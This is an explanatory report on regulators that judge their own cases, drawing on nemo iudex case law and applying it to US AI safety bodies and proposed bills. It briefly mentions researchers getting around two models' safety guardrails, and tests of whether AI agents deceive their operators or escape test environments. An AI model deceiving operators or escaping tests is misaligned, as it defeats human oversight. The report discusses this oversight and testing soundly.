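# Regulators that are parties to their own cases, and what this means for AI safety agencies that also develop or use models

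## What it means for an agency to decide a case it is party to

A regulator is a party to its own case when it decides a dispute in which it also takes a side or has a stake. This is common in modern government. A state medical board may investigate a doctor, file the charge and then vote on whether the doctor keeps a licence. Some public bodies have a further stake because they run, sell or buy the same kind of thing they regulate. Both situations matter for AI safety agencies because some of these agencies also build models or use them in their daily work. In this report, an AI safety agency is a public body that tests, supervises or sanctions advanced AI systems, whether or not it has binding powers today. Lawyers have argued about judges who are also parties for more than four centuries, and most of the vocabulary for the problem comes from lawyers.

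### Adjudication outside the courts

Adjudication means deciding a particular party's rights, duties or penalties, as opposed to making general rules. An agency makes a rule when it requires all frontier models (AI models among the most capable of their time) to pass a security test. If it then finds that one company's model failed and fines the company, it is adjudicating.

In the National Archives' text, the *Administrative Procedure Act*, the 1946 statute on how US federal agencies must proceed, defines adjudication as the process an agency uses to reach an "order", meaning any final disposition in a matter other than rule-making. The line between the two is slightly odd, since licensing counts as adjudication but approving a single company's future prices counts as rule-making. For questions of bias, the everyday sense of adjudication is more useful because it identifies when a particular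 person or company stands to lose something.

A quasi-judicial body, typically a licensing board, is outside the courts but finds facts, applies law to them and issues binding decisions about particular parties. Suppose a patient complains to a state dental board that a dentist drilled the wrong tooth. The board's staff investigate. If they believe the patient, the board files an accusation and a hearing follows, with witnesses and documents. The board then either drops the matter or suspends or revokes the licence. The dentist can go to court, but the decision stands unless a court intervenes.

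A decision must be binding to count as adjudication. Minnesota's supreme court held that the state's Harmful Substance Compensation Board was not acting quasi-judicially, because its decisions bound only claimants who accepted them. By the same reasoning, an AI safety agency that only publishes test results does not adjudicate, even if a bad result does the company serious harm.

The parties in the dentist's case are less obvious. The patient is usually not one. Lunde, Orbovich and McGarraugh (2023) explain in *Parties*, a chapter of a guide to Minnesota procedure, that the person whose complaint starts a case does not normally become a party or gain any control over it, and that the agency may continue even if that person withdraws the complaint. The party opposing the dentist is therefore the board. California's law on formal hearings explicitly defines the parties to include the agency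 and the "respondent", the person the agency accuses (FindLaw, *California Code, Government Code*).

### "Unlike courts"

According to an encyclopedia entry on quasi-judicial bodies, such bodies, "unlike courts, may be a party in a matter" and decide that matter at the same time, "depending on the specifically governing rules". The sentence has no footnote, although several nearby sentences do. It is mostly right, but imprecise on points that matter here.

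The U.S. federal statutory definition of a party covers "a person or agency". Under a second California provision, in FindLaw's *California Code, Government Code* (2025), when one agency takes the action and a separate agency conducts the proceeding, the first is a party and the second is not. An agency that does both is therefore a party to a proceeding it runs. Public employers can be in much the same position. Chief Justice Burger, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court in the *Hortonville* case of 1976, held that teachers dismissed by a school board had no constitutional guarantee that anyone other than the board, their own employer, would make or review the decision.

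The encyclopedia is also right that the answer depends on the governing rules. Minnesota's rules, as published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes (2014), make the agency a party except when it takes part "in a neutral or quasi-judicial capacity only". Lunde and colleagues point out that, under the state's case law, agencies act quasi-judicially in most contested cases and perhaps in all of them, so without the word "only" the exception would leave little or nothing of the rule. In practice, they treat an agency as a party when it seeks to revoke a licence, impose a fine, discharge an employee or deny a benefit, even if it leaves its own name off the notice. They treat it as neutral when it only settles a dispute between others, as Minnesota's Department of Veterans Affairs does when a public employee and an employer disagree about veterans' preference in employment.

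Whether an agency is a party or neutral affects how it may take part in a hearing, where an administrative law judge from a separate state office presides. Under the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Participation by Agency* (2013), an agency that is a party may take part only through testimony and its representative or lawyer. The head of a neutral agency may question witnesses, as far as the judge thinks fit.

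Courts judge their own affairs more often than people suppose, so the contrast between agencies and courts is only loosely accurate. *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (Vermeule, 2012) lists American examples. A federal judge rules on motions asking her to step aside for bias, on her own immunity from lawsuits, and on whether to hold people in contempt for disobeying her orders. Judges also rule on the constitutionality of laws that set judges' pay. Every available judge may have the same interest in a case about pay, and courts then apply the rule of necessity, which lets an interested decision-maker decide when no one else legally can. *The Rule of Necessity* (Bayer, 2007) reports a surprising number of such cases in the federal appeals courts and the Supreme Court.

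Still, courts differ from agencies. The judge starts the case in only one of these examples, contempt, and even there does not send out investigators to look for offenders. Self-judging is an awkward exception for courts, whereas Vermeule calls the combination of making rules, prosecuting and adjudicating "ubiquitous" in agencies. It would therefore be accurate to say that agencies are unlike most courts most of the time.

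The sentence is also too broad about quasi-judicial bodies. Arbitration panels fit the usual definition, and nobody would accept an arbitrator who was suing one of the two sides. Also, a rule that allows an agency to decide its own case does not show that the agency will decide it well. In the United States, the accepted view since *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975) is that acting as both accuser and adjudicator does not by itself violate due process, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Accusers as Adjudicators in Agency Enforcement Proceedings*.

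### No one may be judge in their own cause

The classic objection is the Latin maxim *nemo iudex in sua causa*, which means that no one may be judge in their own cause. A variant that fits this subject more exactly holds that no one can be litigant and judge at the same time. Vermeule traces the idea to the law code of the Roman emperor Justinian and, in English law, to *Bonham's Case* of 1610. That case, the leading precedent, concerned a licensing board, a college of physicians that Parliament had given power to punish people who practised medicine without a licence. Sir Edward Coke, the chief justice, held that the physicians could not be "judges, ministers, and parties" all at once.

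Vermeule describes the maxim as having a core and a series of outer rings. At the core, the judge is a named party to the case. In the next ring, the judge is not a party but will gain or lose money by the result. Then come cases where the judge's friends or relatives have money at stake, followed by cases where the judge's whole institution gains and the judge gets only a fraction of the benefit. In the outermost ring, the judge may have no interest at all, but the circumstances might lead a reasonable person to suspect one. Agreement about the maxim is strongest at the core, and most hard questions about agencies come from the outer rings.

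The maxim rests on accuracy and public confidence. A judge with something to gain is more likely to get the facts or the law wrong, and both the losing side and people watching need grounds to believe that the hearing was fair. The U.S. Supreme Court gave both reasons in *Marshall v. Jerrico, Inc.* (1980). Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote for the Court that a neutral judge guards against decisions based on a distorted view of the facts or the law, and also preserves "the feeling, so important to a popular government, that justice has been done".

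Thomas Hobbes made the same distinction in 1651, in a passage of *Leviathan* that Vermeule reprints. Hobbes presumed that everyone acts for their own benefit, which makes them unfit to arbitrate their own disputes. He added that even a perfectly fit person should not judge their own case, because the other side would have an equal claim to be judge. He also wrote that "no man can be obliged to trust" an arbitrator who stands to profit from one side's victory.

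Accuracy and trust are worth keeping apart, because an agency can have one without the other. If auditors re-ran every test behind an agency's last fifty decisions and found no mistakes, that would be good evidence of accuracy. But if the agency then took away a company's licence and had a stake in the result, the company might still have no reason to accept the decision, particularly if the agency kept its test questions secret. An agency that everyone trusts can also be wrong much of the time.

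Vermeule calls the maxim an "exaggerated and misleading half-truth". He argues that impartiality is one good among several, and that it competes with expertise, institutional independence and the energy officials bring to their work. Sometimes no impartial decision-maker exists, so moving the decision only changes whose bias affects it. This seems a sound argument against treating the maxim as decisive, but it is a much weaker argument against asking whether an agency is judging its own case, and Vermeule does not use it that way. On his view, a critic who has found a conflict of roles must also ask whether anyone could avoid it, and whether avoiding it would do more good than harm. For an AI agency, the answers depend on which conflict it has.

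### Four roles

An agency has a dual role when it decides a case in which it is also accuser, operator, competitor or customer. These roles are easiest to compare with everything else held fixed. Suppose an AI agency, the Authority, has a single safety rule: nobody may deploy a frontier model unless it refuses at least 99 percent of a standard set of requests for help in breaking into computer networks. Testers run the set three times on a model, and it refuses 99.3, 99.1 and 98.6 percent of the requests. The model passes on its average, which is exactly 99.0 percent, but fails on its worst run. The rule's drafters forgot to specify which figure counts.

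An honest official could decide either way here. Gaps like this leave the most room for structural bias, which comes from an institution's position and incentives, however honest its officials are.

The Authority is the accuser in the cases it decides, because it investigates and brings the charges. Suppose its investigators have spent a year on a developer called Alder and have announced the charge at a press conference. The Authority's board must now choose between the average and the worst run. It would be tempted to convict, since an acquittal would mean a wasted year and a public embarrassment. Law & Liberty's *Combining Executive and Judicial Power* argues more generally that agencies that adjudicate their own prosecutions may bend the outcome towards their own interests instead of following the law. This argument is based on incentives, not measurements. A high conviction rate would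 not prove it either, because investigators who are short of time tend to drop weak cases before filing charges.

The maxim applies to an accuser only if the accuser also decides the case. In *Jerrico*, a regional official of the U.S. Department of Labor had fined a restaurant company $103,000 for employing children illegally, of which $84,500 was for doing so wilfully. An administrative law judge then heard the case afresh, decided that the violations were not wilful, and cut the total to $18,500. The company complained that the official was biased because money from fines went back to the agency. The Supreme Court answered that he was not acting as a judge, because he heard no witnesses and ruled on no disputed questions, and that the law allows prosecutors some zeal.

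The Authority is an **operator** when the case concerns a system that it built or deployed. Suppose it runs a model that sorts incident reports from developers, and the three refusal rates belong to that model. Here the Authority is tempted to be lenient. If the worst run counts, it has to switch off a tool that its staff rely on and admit that it broke its own rule. It can avoid both by taking the average or, more easily still, by never opening a case. An operator's bias is therefore probably harder to spot than an accuser's, because without a charge there is no hearing and no losing party to appeal.

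The Authority is a **competitor** when it offers a system of its own and judges rival systems. Suppose it supplies a model to hospitals and city governments, and Alder sells them an alternative. The refusal rates at issue are again Alder's. The Authority is tempted to be harsh, because a failing grade removes Alder's product and sends its users to the Authority. The strength of this temptation depends on what the Authority gains from extra users. It gains a lot if its budget grows with them, but perhaps only prestige if the budget is fixed and the model is free. In a closely similar case, the US Supreme Court did not let a state board of optometrists hear charges against optometrists who competed with its members.

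**Customer.** The Authority buys from the company it judges. Suppose it uses Alder's model under a three-year contract. The contract could bias its decision either way. A finding against Alder might deprive the Authority of a tool it needs and make its purchasing officers look careless, which gives it a reason to take the average. But if the Authority is unhappy with the contract, a finding against Alder might be an inexpensive way to end it, and the threat of one might lower the price. The ease of switching suppliers probably matters most, because an agency with no alternative has more to lose from a ban than one with three other bids.

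Formal party status is a poor guide to these roles. Under Lunde and colleagues' test, an Authority that fines Alder is a party. But if a hospital complains about Alder and the Authority merely rules between the two, it would count as neutral under the same test, even if its staff used Alder's model every working day or its own product stood to gain Alder's customers. In Vermeule's terms, an agency acting as accuser or operator is at or near the core of the maxim, while one that is a competitor or customer belongs in the outer rings, where it has a real interest in the case but is not formally a party.

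An agency can also have more than one role at once. The Authority could buy Alder's model, offer a rival to it and prosecute Alder, all in the same year. These roles would create opposing incentives, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Which incentive prevails may depend on whether the purchasing department or the enforcement department has more influence with the board at the time.

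### Three situations that look similar

An agency is not judging its own case when it defends a decision on appeal before an outside court. People often confuse this position with a dual role, partly because case titles make the agency look like the company's opponent. For example, an employee of Atlas Roofing, a construction company, died after the company failed to cover roof openings adequately. The Secretary of Labor assessed a $600 penalty, and a separate body, the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, affirmed it. The company then asked an appeal court to review the Commission's order, as Chief Judge Brown recounts at the start of the court's opinion. The Commission had not accused the company, and the court was now deciding the case.

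A private conflict of interest is different again, because it belongs to a person. An official who owns shares in Alder has one, and so does an official whose sister runs the company. The usual remedy is recusal, in which the official steps aside and a colleague takes over. The cases of two Ohio mayors, which the Supreme Court recalled in *Jerrico*, show the difference. The first sat as a judge and drew part of his salary from the fees and costs he imposed. The second, in another town, got nothing extra for himself, but his court's takings made up a substantial share of the village's revenue, and he was responsible for the village's finances. The Court objected to both arrangements. A different judge with a fixed salary would have solved the first problem. The second conflict came with the office, as it does in a dual role, so any mayor of that town would have faced the same temptation.

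Critics most often accuse regulators of capture, which means that the regulated industry has come to steer its regulator, for example by lobbying, by holding out the prospect of well-paid jobs, or by being the only source of technical information. This pressure comes from outside the agency and usually favours leniency, at least towards established firms. A dual role creates pressure from within, and as accuser or competitor the agency has reason to be too hard on industry. If all the lobbying and job offers stopped, a captured regulator would start to recover. The pressures of a dual role would remain, because an accuser would still want a conviction after a year's work on the case, and an operator would still not want to switch off a tool it used.

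An agency that is Alder's customer is the hard case, because if it cannot do without Alder's model, it may treat Alder just as a captured agency would. But the dependence comes from the agency's own purchase, so the agency can end it by buying elsewhere or building a replacement. Building is also a standard suggestion for agencies that rely too heavily on industry's expertise. It may well reduce the risk of capture, but an agency that builds and runs its own model becomes an operator.

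## AI authorities that also build, fund, buy or run AI

The imaginary Authority could ban Alder's model, but as of December 2026, no US agency devoted to AI safety has that kind of power. Federal testers examine a model if its developer lets them, and report their findings to other officials. The European Commission has more power, since it can fine developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

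Most dual roles in American AI policy are only partly in place. Several departments already research or run AI, and bills and draft legislation in Congress would let some of them decide cases about it.

### The Commerce Department's testing centre

The main testing body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small unit of the Commerce Department. Until autumn 2026 it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and writing about the bills often still uses that name. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind. CAISSI evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities, and it has a role in the administration's arrangements for testing models before deployment, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

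CAISSI cannot fine a developer or keep a model off the market, and it is not a quasi-judicial body, because its conclusions bind nobody. It also has no right to see a model. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, point out that evaluators get access only at a company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was chief AI advisor at CAISSI's parent institute.

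The centre also has a small budget and unstable leadership. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). In April the administration hired a director and fired them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute is now also acting director. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform. Members of Congress began asking why in August. By then, OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

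CAISSI's line of command is now unclear. In October, Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the centre. A White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce for the move. The arrangement was apparently still informal by early November. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

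The same story calls CAISSI "an independent division" of the department, which seems too strong because the Secretary can invite two White House officials to help run it. Critics worry that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it prominence and perhaps money. There is little evidence yet for either view. The ABC News story describes no altered finding, but outsiders would struggle to notice one because the centre no longer publishes.

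A White House reporting line ties the testers to people with an interest in the results, although it is not one of the four roles. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, became the administration's AI czar in October, with the task of coordinating federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI. The White House's AI website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, describes a race that the country intends to win. An official with that job would not welcome a bad report on the leading American model, even if the official owned no shares and had never bought a model.

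CAISSI's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has an AI research programme, which is a weaker stake than a product with customers. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page that the institute revised in September 2026, lists research and development among its AI work, along with testing, standards and putting good practice into effect. But if CAISSI could punish companies, it would probably judge them by standards that NIST had written, and a company that challenged one of the tests would be asking NIST to admit a mistake.

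Car safety shows that much of this is normal. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration both crash-tests cars and sets national standards, and combining these roles has not given it a bad reputation. But it does not make cars, and it publishes its test results.

### A voluntary review and a binding letter

The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, holds a more unusual combination of powers under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026. National security officials build classified benchmarks that measure how good a model is at cyber operations. The NSA's director then decides which models meet the classified threshold and so count as "covered frontier models". Participating developers give the government access to each covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to a first group of "trusted partners", such as operators of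 critical infrastructure.

The director sets the standard and also decides whether a model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this because no outsider with technical knowledge can catch a mistake. That criticism is fair, but it mainly concerns accuracy. The director may also have a conflict of interest. Labelling a model "covered" gives the government early access to it, and an intelligence service has obvious uses for a model that is good at breaking into networks, so the director would have some reason to set the threshold low. If the NSA then used the models in its own operations, it would also be a customer or an operator.

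As a remedy, the Federation proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MITRE or MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. These centres take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. But several of them work for the same defence and intelligence agencies that run the benchmarking, and the Federation counts those relationships as an advantage. The relationships may well help the centres catch technical errors. They do less to reassure a developer who suspects that the government wants a particular answer, and defence agencies can come into conflict with their suppliers, as the Pentagon has with Anthropic.

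People disagree about whether the review is really voluntary. The order rules out mandatory licensing before deployment (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*), but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) takes much the same view, saying that a bill to create formal licences would in effect put the administration's current approach into law. The administration has not published its framework, so it is unclear even which models it covers. The best evidence of whether the review is voluntary would be what happened to a company that refused to take part.

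An episode from the same month suggests that companies have reason to be careful. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which notifies an individual exporter that a particular item needs a licence. According to Mills, the letter required export licences for the company's Mythos and Fable models after researchers found ways around their safety guardrails. It was the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

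The letter was adjudication in the everyday sense, because it was binding and concerned one company and two named models. The department also seems to have started the case it decided, which would make it the accuser too. A developer thinking of skipping a voluntary test would probably remember the letter, though it would be a stretch to call it a penalty for skipping one. CAISSI belongs to the same department, so its test results could one day be the evidence for letters like this.

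For everything else, the administration relies largely on companies to police themselves. In September, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The White House then set up a Super Intelligence Force and gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. By early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance with the pact. An auditor can report that a company has broken a promise, but someone else would have to decide the consequences.

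### The Energy Department

The Energy Department is an example of how a dual role can arise by accident. Its national laboratories are part of the Genesis Mission, which the administration launched on November 24, 2025, to apply AI to hard scientific problems. The programme joins 15 federal agencies with universities, industry and the laboratories. The department is therefore running AI itself in partnership with companies, and AI developers are the obvious partners.

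In the same year, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill that would have had this department evaluate frontier models. Hawley complained more generally, in Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025), that under current rules "the corporations do whatever they want". If both plans had gone ahead, the department would have judged frontier models while depending on them, though nothing suggests that the senators meant to create this conflict of roles.

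For example, laboratory scientists might have spent two years building their experiments around Alder's model when the department's own evaluators found that it failed a safety test. As Alder's customer, the department would have a great deal to lose from a ban. If the laboratories offered universities a rival model, the department would be a competitor, and if the failing model were the laboratories' own, it would be an operator.

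National security expertise is a good reason to test models in a department like this. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a Democratic aide on the Senate Commerce Committee said that testing a model's ability to design a biological or nuclear weapon might need such expertise. Few private testers have much of it. The aide said third parties might be better placed to test whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. A department could run the weapons tests without also deciding what happens to the company whose model it tests.

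The table shows the position in December 2026. The last column gives the role each body has, or would have if it decided a case about a frontier developer.

| Body | What it can do to a developer now | Its own involvement with AI | Role in a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Test by agreement and advise | Its parent institute does AI research and writes standards | Accuser, if it could also bring charges |
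| Director of the NSA | Decide which models a voluntary review covers | The government receives those models before release | Customer or operator, if the agency uses them |
| Commerce Department | Require an export licence | AI research through NIST | Accuser |
| Energy Department | No general power over model releases | Runs AI with industry in the Genesis Mission | Operator for its own models; customer or competitor for others |

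Only the Commerce Department has adjudicated in any ordinary sense, and it did so under export rules.

Britain's AI Security Institute has a larger budget, but it also tests and advises without deciding cases. The European Commission can both investigate a model's developer and impose the fine, which makes it both accuser and judge. A separate body, the European Data Protection Supervisor, supervises the EU institutions' own use of AI, so the Commission does not supervise its own tools.

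### Who would decide under the American bills

Hashim and colleagues compare three proposals that would each put a new regulator in the US Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None is law. The proposals differ in who finds the facts and how a case begins.

| Proposal | Who would test | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | An Office of AI Security in Commerce could order corrections, without binding federal safety standards |
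| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Approve or refuse each advanced model before its release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block a release that looks unacceptably dangerous |

The SAFE AI Act would most clearly make the government an accuser. Government staff would work inside Alder's offices, test its models before it used or released them, and report any failure. The head of a department would then decide how to respond to a problem that the government's own staff had found. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) says that a developer could also face civil penalties, and it promises strong oversight with due process. Much will depend on how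 the final text turns that promise into a procedure.

Outside testers, as in the other two bills, would remove some of the pressure. If a verification organisation finds that Alder's model failed, the department has not spent a year building the case, so it has less to lose by rejecting the finding. But verification organisations need income, and if Alder can choose and pay its own verifier, the evidence the department receives may favour Alder.

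Under MONITOR, a developer would also have to wait for a licence before selling its model, whereas under a system of fines it can keep selling until the agency acts. An agency that offered a rival model could then harm Alder just by being slow, without making a finding that a court could examine. On the other hand, licensing doesn't require an official to accuse anyone. The agency responds to Alder's application, so it has no prosecution to defend, although refusing a licence is still adjudication.

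The revised FRONTIER Act has a different weakness. Officials who can order corrections need a standard to judge a model by, but Hashim and colleagues describe this bill as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. The office might rely instead on its staff's sense of what is dangerous, or on a company's own safety promises. Either would leave a gap like the one in the Authority's refusal rule.

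The SAFE AI Act's timing creates a similar gap. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt models would take effect almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would do so only after 18 months. Starting the emergency power early makes sense, since it would be of little use if delayed that long, but the Secretary might have to decide the first and hardest cases before much of the ordinary system was running.

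The same bill would also let the centre, which Hashim and colleagues still call CAISI, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. The centre could also require a specified level of human oversight, which in effect would let it ban fully automated AI research. These would be large powers for a body that now has $10 million a year and an acting director. Using them would also affect the government's own plans, because a department that relies on frontier models gets better tools when its suppliers move faster. Such a department might therefore want loose limits, even if its safety staff wanted tight ones.

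All three proposals place the regulator in a department whose traditional job is to promote American industry. Promotion is not one of the four roles, since a department can encourage an industry without selling or buying anything. But it pushes the department towards allowing the release of American models. It also makes the regulator's position within the department important.

The history of the FRONTIER Act shows how easily drafters can overlook this. An earlier draft bill, the Great American AI Act, included a proposal to write the testing centre into law under a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's July version dropped the centre and gave its duties to a new Under Secretary. According to an online analysis, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the Commerce Secretary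 would have chosen this official too, with no set process or Senate vote. The department's other Under Secretaries all need the president's nomination and the Senate's consent. The analysis attributes the difference to a change of job title between drafts, which seems plausible. Whether or not it was deliberate, the country's chief AI regulator would have owed the job to one cabinet member.

The July bill, H.R. 9925, also left unclear, apparently by accident, whether it would cover the government's own models. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the original training run and any later substantial modification. A frontier developer was any "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that had trained such a model or begun to, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A company that trains such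 a model and sells subscriptions would plainly qualify, but a national laboratory that trains one for government scientists may not, because it is unclear whether the laboratory operates in commerce.

If the definition excludes the laboratory, no rule applies to the government's model, so the regulator never has to judge it. If the definition includes the laboratory, one part of the executive branch would have to decide whether another had broken the law. A sentence in the definitions could settle whether the laboratory is covered, and it would be better to write it before a laboratory trains a model that large.

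The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on July 23, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown of systems capable of "catastrophic harm". This would move the shutdown decision from Commerce to Homeland Security, which could still be a customer of the developer. If its own staff used the system, the order would switch off their tool too.

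According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Senate negotiators were working in September on a separate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Unlike the three Commerce bills, that draft would override state AI laws. A state regulator that neither builds nor buys frontier models can act when a federal agency with a conflict of interest does not, but only if federal law allows it.

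Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework in October that gives more detail about testing models than about judging violations. NIST would write the standards, the government and third parties would test models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm compliance. Enforcement is undecided, though a committee aide told Roll Call that it could involve civil or criminal penalties, depending on the violation. The type of penalty affects who judges the case, because only a court can convict a company of a crime, whereas an agency may well impose a civil penalty itself. Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chair, has said he would like a role for "independent judges" in AI safety.

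### A regulator that the industry pays for

The White House has also been considering a body outside the government. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. The brokers pay for FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which the Treasury Secretary had helped develop.

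Under Hassabis's version, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required to deploy a model in the United States. Once it was required, a failing result could keep a product off the market, and the body would in effect be deciding cases.

Such a body doesn't need to build, buy or run a model, so it could avoid three of the four roles. But its money comes from the companies it judges. Nguyen and colleagues compare this with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid for the ratings of their own bonds. FINRA tries to address the problem by having more public governors than industry governors. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because the public governors' own interests can shift over time and change the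 board's priorities.

They would divide up both the work and its funding. Only money from outside the industry would fund the work of defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. AI companies could pay for shared testing equipment, and institutions with a record of serving the public interest would carry out the evaluations. A small group with security clearances could use government intelligence to improve the tests, but the government would not write them. The design is careful about making results trustworthy, but it does not assign anyone to decide what happens to a company whose model fails. If a federal department decides, its own AI purchases and projects could again create a conflict of interest.

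## When an interest in the outcome disqualifies a decision-maker

A stake in a case does not automatically disqualify an official from deciding it. Judges have had to work out, mostly in disputes about fines, how large and direct the stake must be. They have been much more lenient toward ministers who decide on their own government's projects.

### Judges who kept part of the fine

The physicians in *Bonham's Case* had money at stake as well as authority. Thomas Bonham, a doctor with a Cambridge degree, began practising in London in 1606. The censors of the College of Physicians, who examined doctors, thought his answers inadequate, refused him a licence and fined him £5. When he carried on practising, they had him imprisoned, and he sued them for false imprisonment.

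Coke, in *Dr. Bonham's Case*, gave five reasons for reading the censors' powers narrowly. One was that the censors took half of what an unlicensed doctor forfeited, which made them parties to any case about a licence. He concluded that the College's charter let them fine and imprison doctors for practising badly, but not for practising without permission, which was all Bonham had done.

Coke added that the common law could override an Act of Parliament that was "against common right and reason". English courts did not keep that power, so Parliament can give a decision to an interested judge if it says so clearly. American courts can strike down statutes that conflict with the Constitution, and they have struck down laws that gave judges an interest in convicting.

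The U.S. Supreme Court case *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927) concerned an Ohio mayor who was paid extra for convicting people. His village, North College Hill, had 1,104 inhabitants, but state law let him try Prohibition offences from all over a county of more than half a million. He convicted Tumey of possessing liquor and fined him $100. The mayor received $12 for the conviction and would have received nothing for an acquittal. Between May and December 1923, he made $696.35 from such fees, on top of his salary.

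The "Liquor Court", as people called it, also raised money for the village. It collected more than $20,000 in fines over the same months, and $4,471.25 of this went into the village's general funds. When a majority of the voters signed a petition against the system, the mayor replied that he would continue the court only if the village needed the money.

Chief Justice Taft wrote that a procedure denies due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal proceedings, if it "would offer a possible temptation to the average man as a judge" to favour the prosecution. Because the test is about an average judge, Tumey did not have to show that the mayor was corrupt. Ohio's lawyers argued that Tumey was clearly guilty and had received the minimum fine, but Taft answered that Tumey had a right to an impartial judge whatever the evidence. An impartial judge might well have convicted Tumey too,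 so the decision protects trust in the hearing even when the verdict's accuracy is not in doubt.

Taft objected both to the $12 fee and to the mayor's responsibility for the village's finances. In *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether that responsibility alone was enough to disqualify a mayor, because the mayor of Monroeville, also in Ohio, kept none of the money his court collected. He had fined a driver $50 for each of two traffic offences. From 1964 to 1968, his court supplied between 37 and 51 percent of the village's revenue each year, and about 42 percent over the whole period.

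The justices ruled against the mayor by seven votes to two. The record also shows unusually clearly how an institution behaves when it depends on fines. When a new state law threatened to reduce the court's powers, the village hired management consultants to study the loss of revenue. The police chief testified that, whenever he had a choice, he charged people under a village ordinance instead of a state statute. Fines in ordinance cases went to the village, and fines in state cases to the county.

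Ohio offered drivers a completely new trial in a county court, but the majority thought this did not solve the problem. A mayor who might be reversed later still has the same reason to convict, and the driver was entitled to a neutral judge from the start. Justice White dissented. He was unwilling to assume that mayors would routinely break their oaths, and would have looked for bias case by case. That would be fairer to honest mayors, but a driver with a $50 fine has almost no way to prove what a mayor was thinking, so White's approach would probably have left most biased decisions standing.

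The Court had accepted a weaker link in *Dugan v. Ohio* (1928). The mayor of Xenia also sat as a judge, but he was only one of five commissioners who governed the city, and a city manager shared the executive work. The Court considered his link to the city's finances too remote to justify presuming a bias towards conviction.

### How much less the law asks of a prosecutor

The agency in *Marshall v. Jerrico* could use the fines it collected from employers of child labour, but it hardly depended on them. In 1977, the highest of the three years on record, it collected $650,000, about two-thirds of 1 percent of the nearly $99 million Congress gave it. It returned $870,000 unspent that same year. The regional official could gain from fining a restaurant too heavily only if headquarters sent the money to his office, his superiors approved more spending on enforcement, and the administrative law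 judge upheld the fine. The judge's office had a separate budget and received none of the money.

In *Jerrico*, the U.S. Supreme Court expressly left open whether an interest below 1 percent would disqualify a judge, since the official in that case was acting as a prosecutor. It also said that prosecutors' interests have limits, but did not specify them.

| Case | Who gained from a conviction or fine | What the official did | Result |
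|---|---|---|---|
| *Tumey* (1927) | The mayor, by $12 a case, and his village | Judged | Disqualified |
| *Dugan* (1928) | The city, whose finances the mayor did not control | Judged | Allowed |
| *Ward* (1972) | The village, for about 42 percent of its revenue | Judged | Disqualified |
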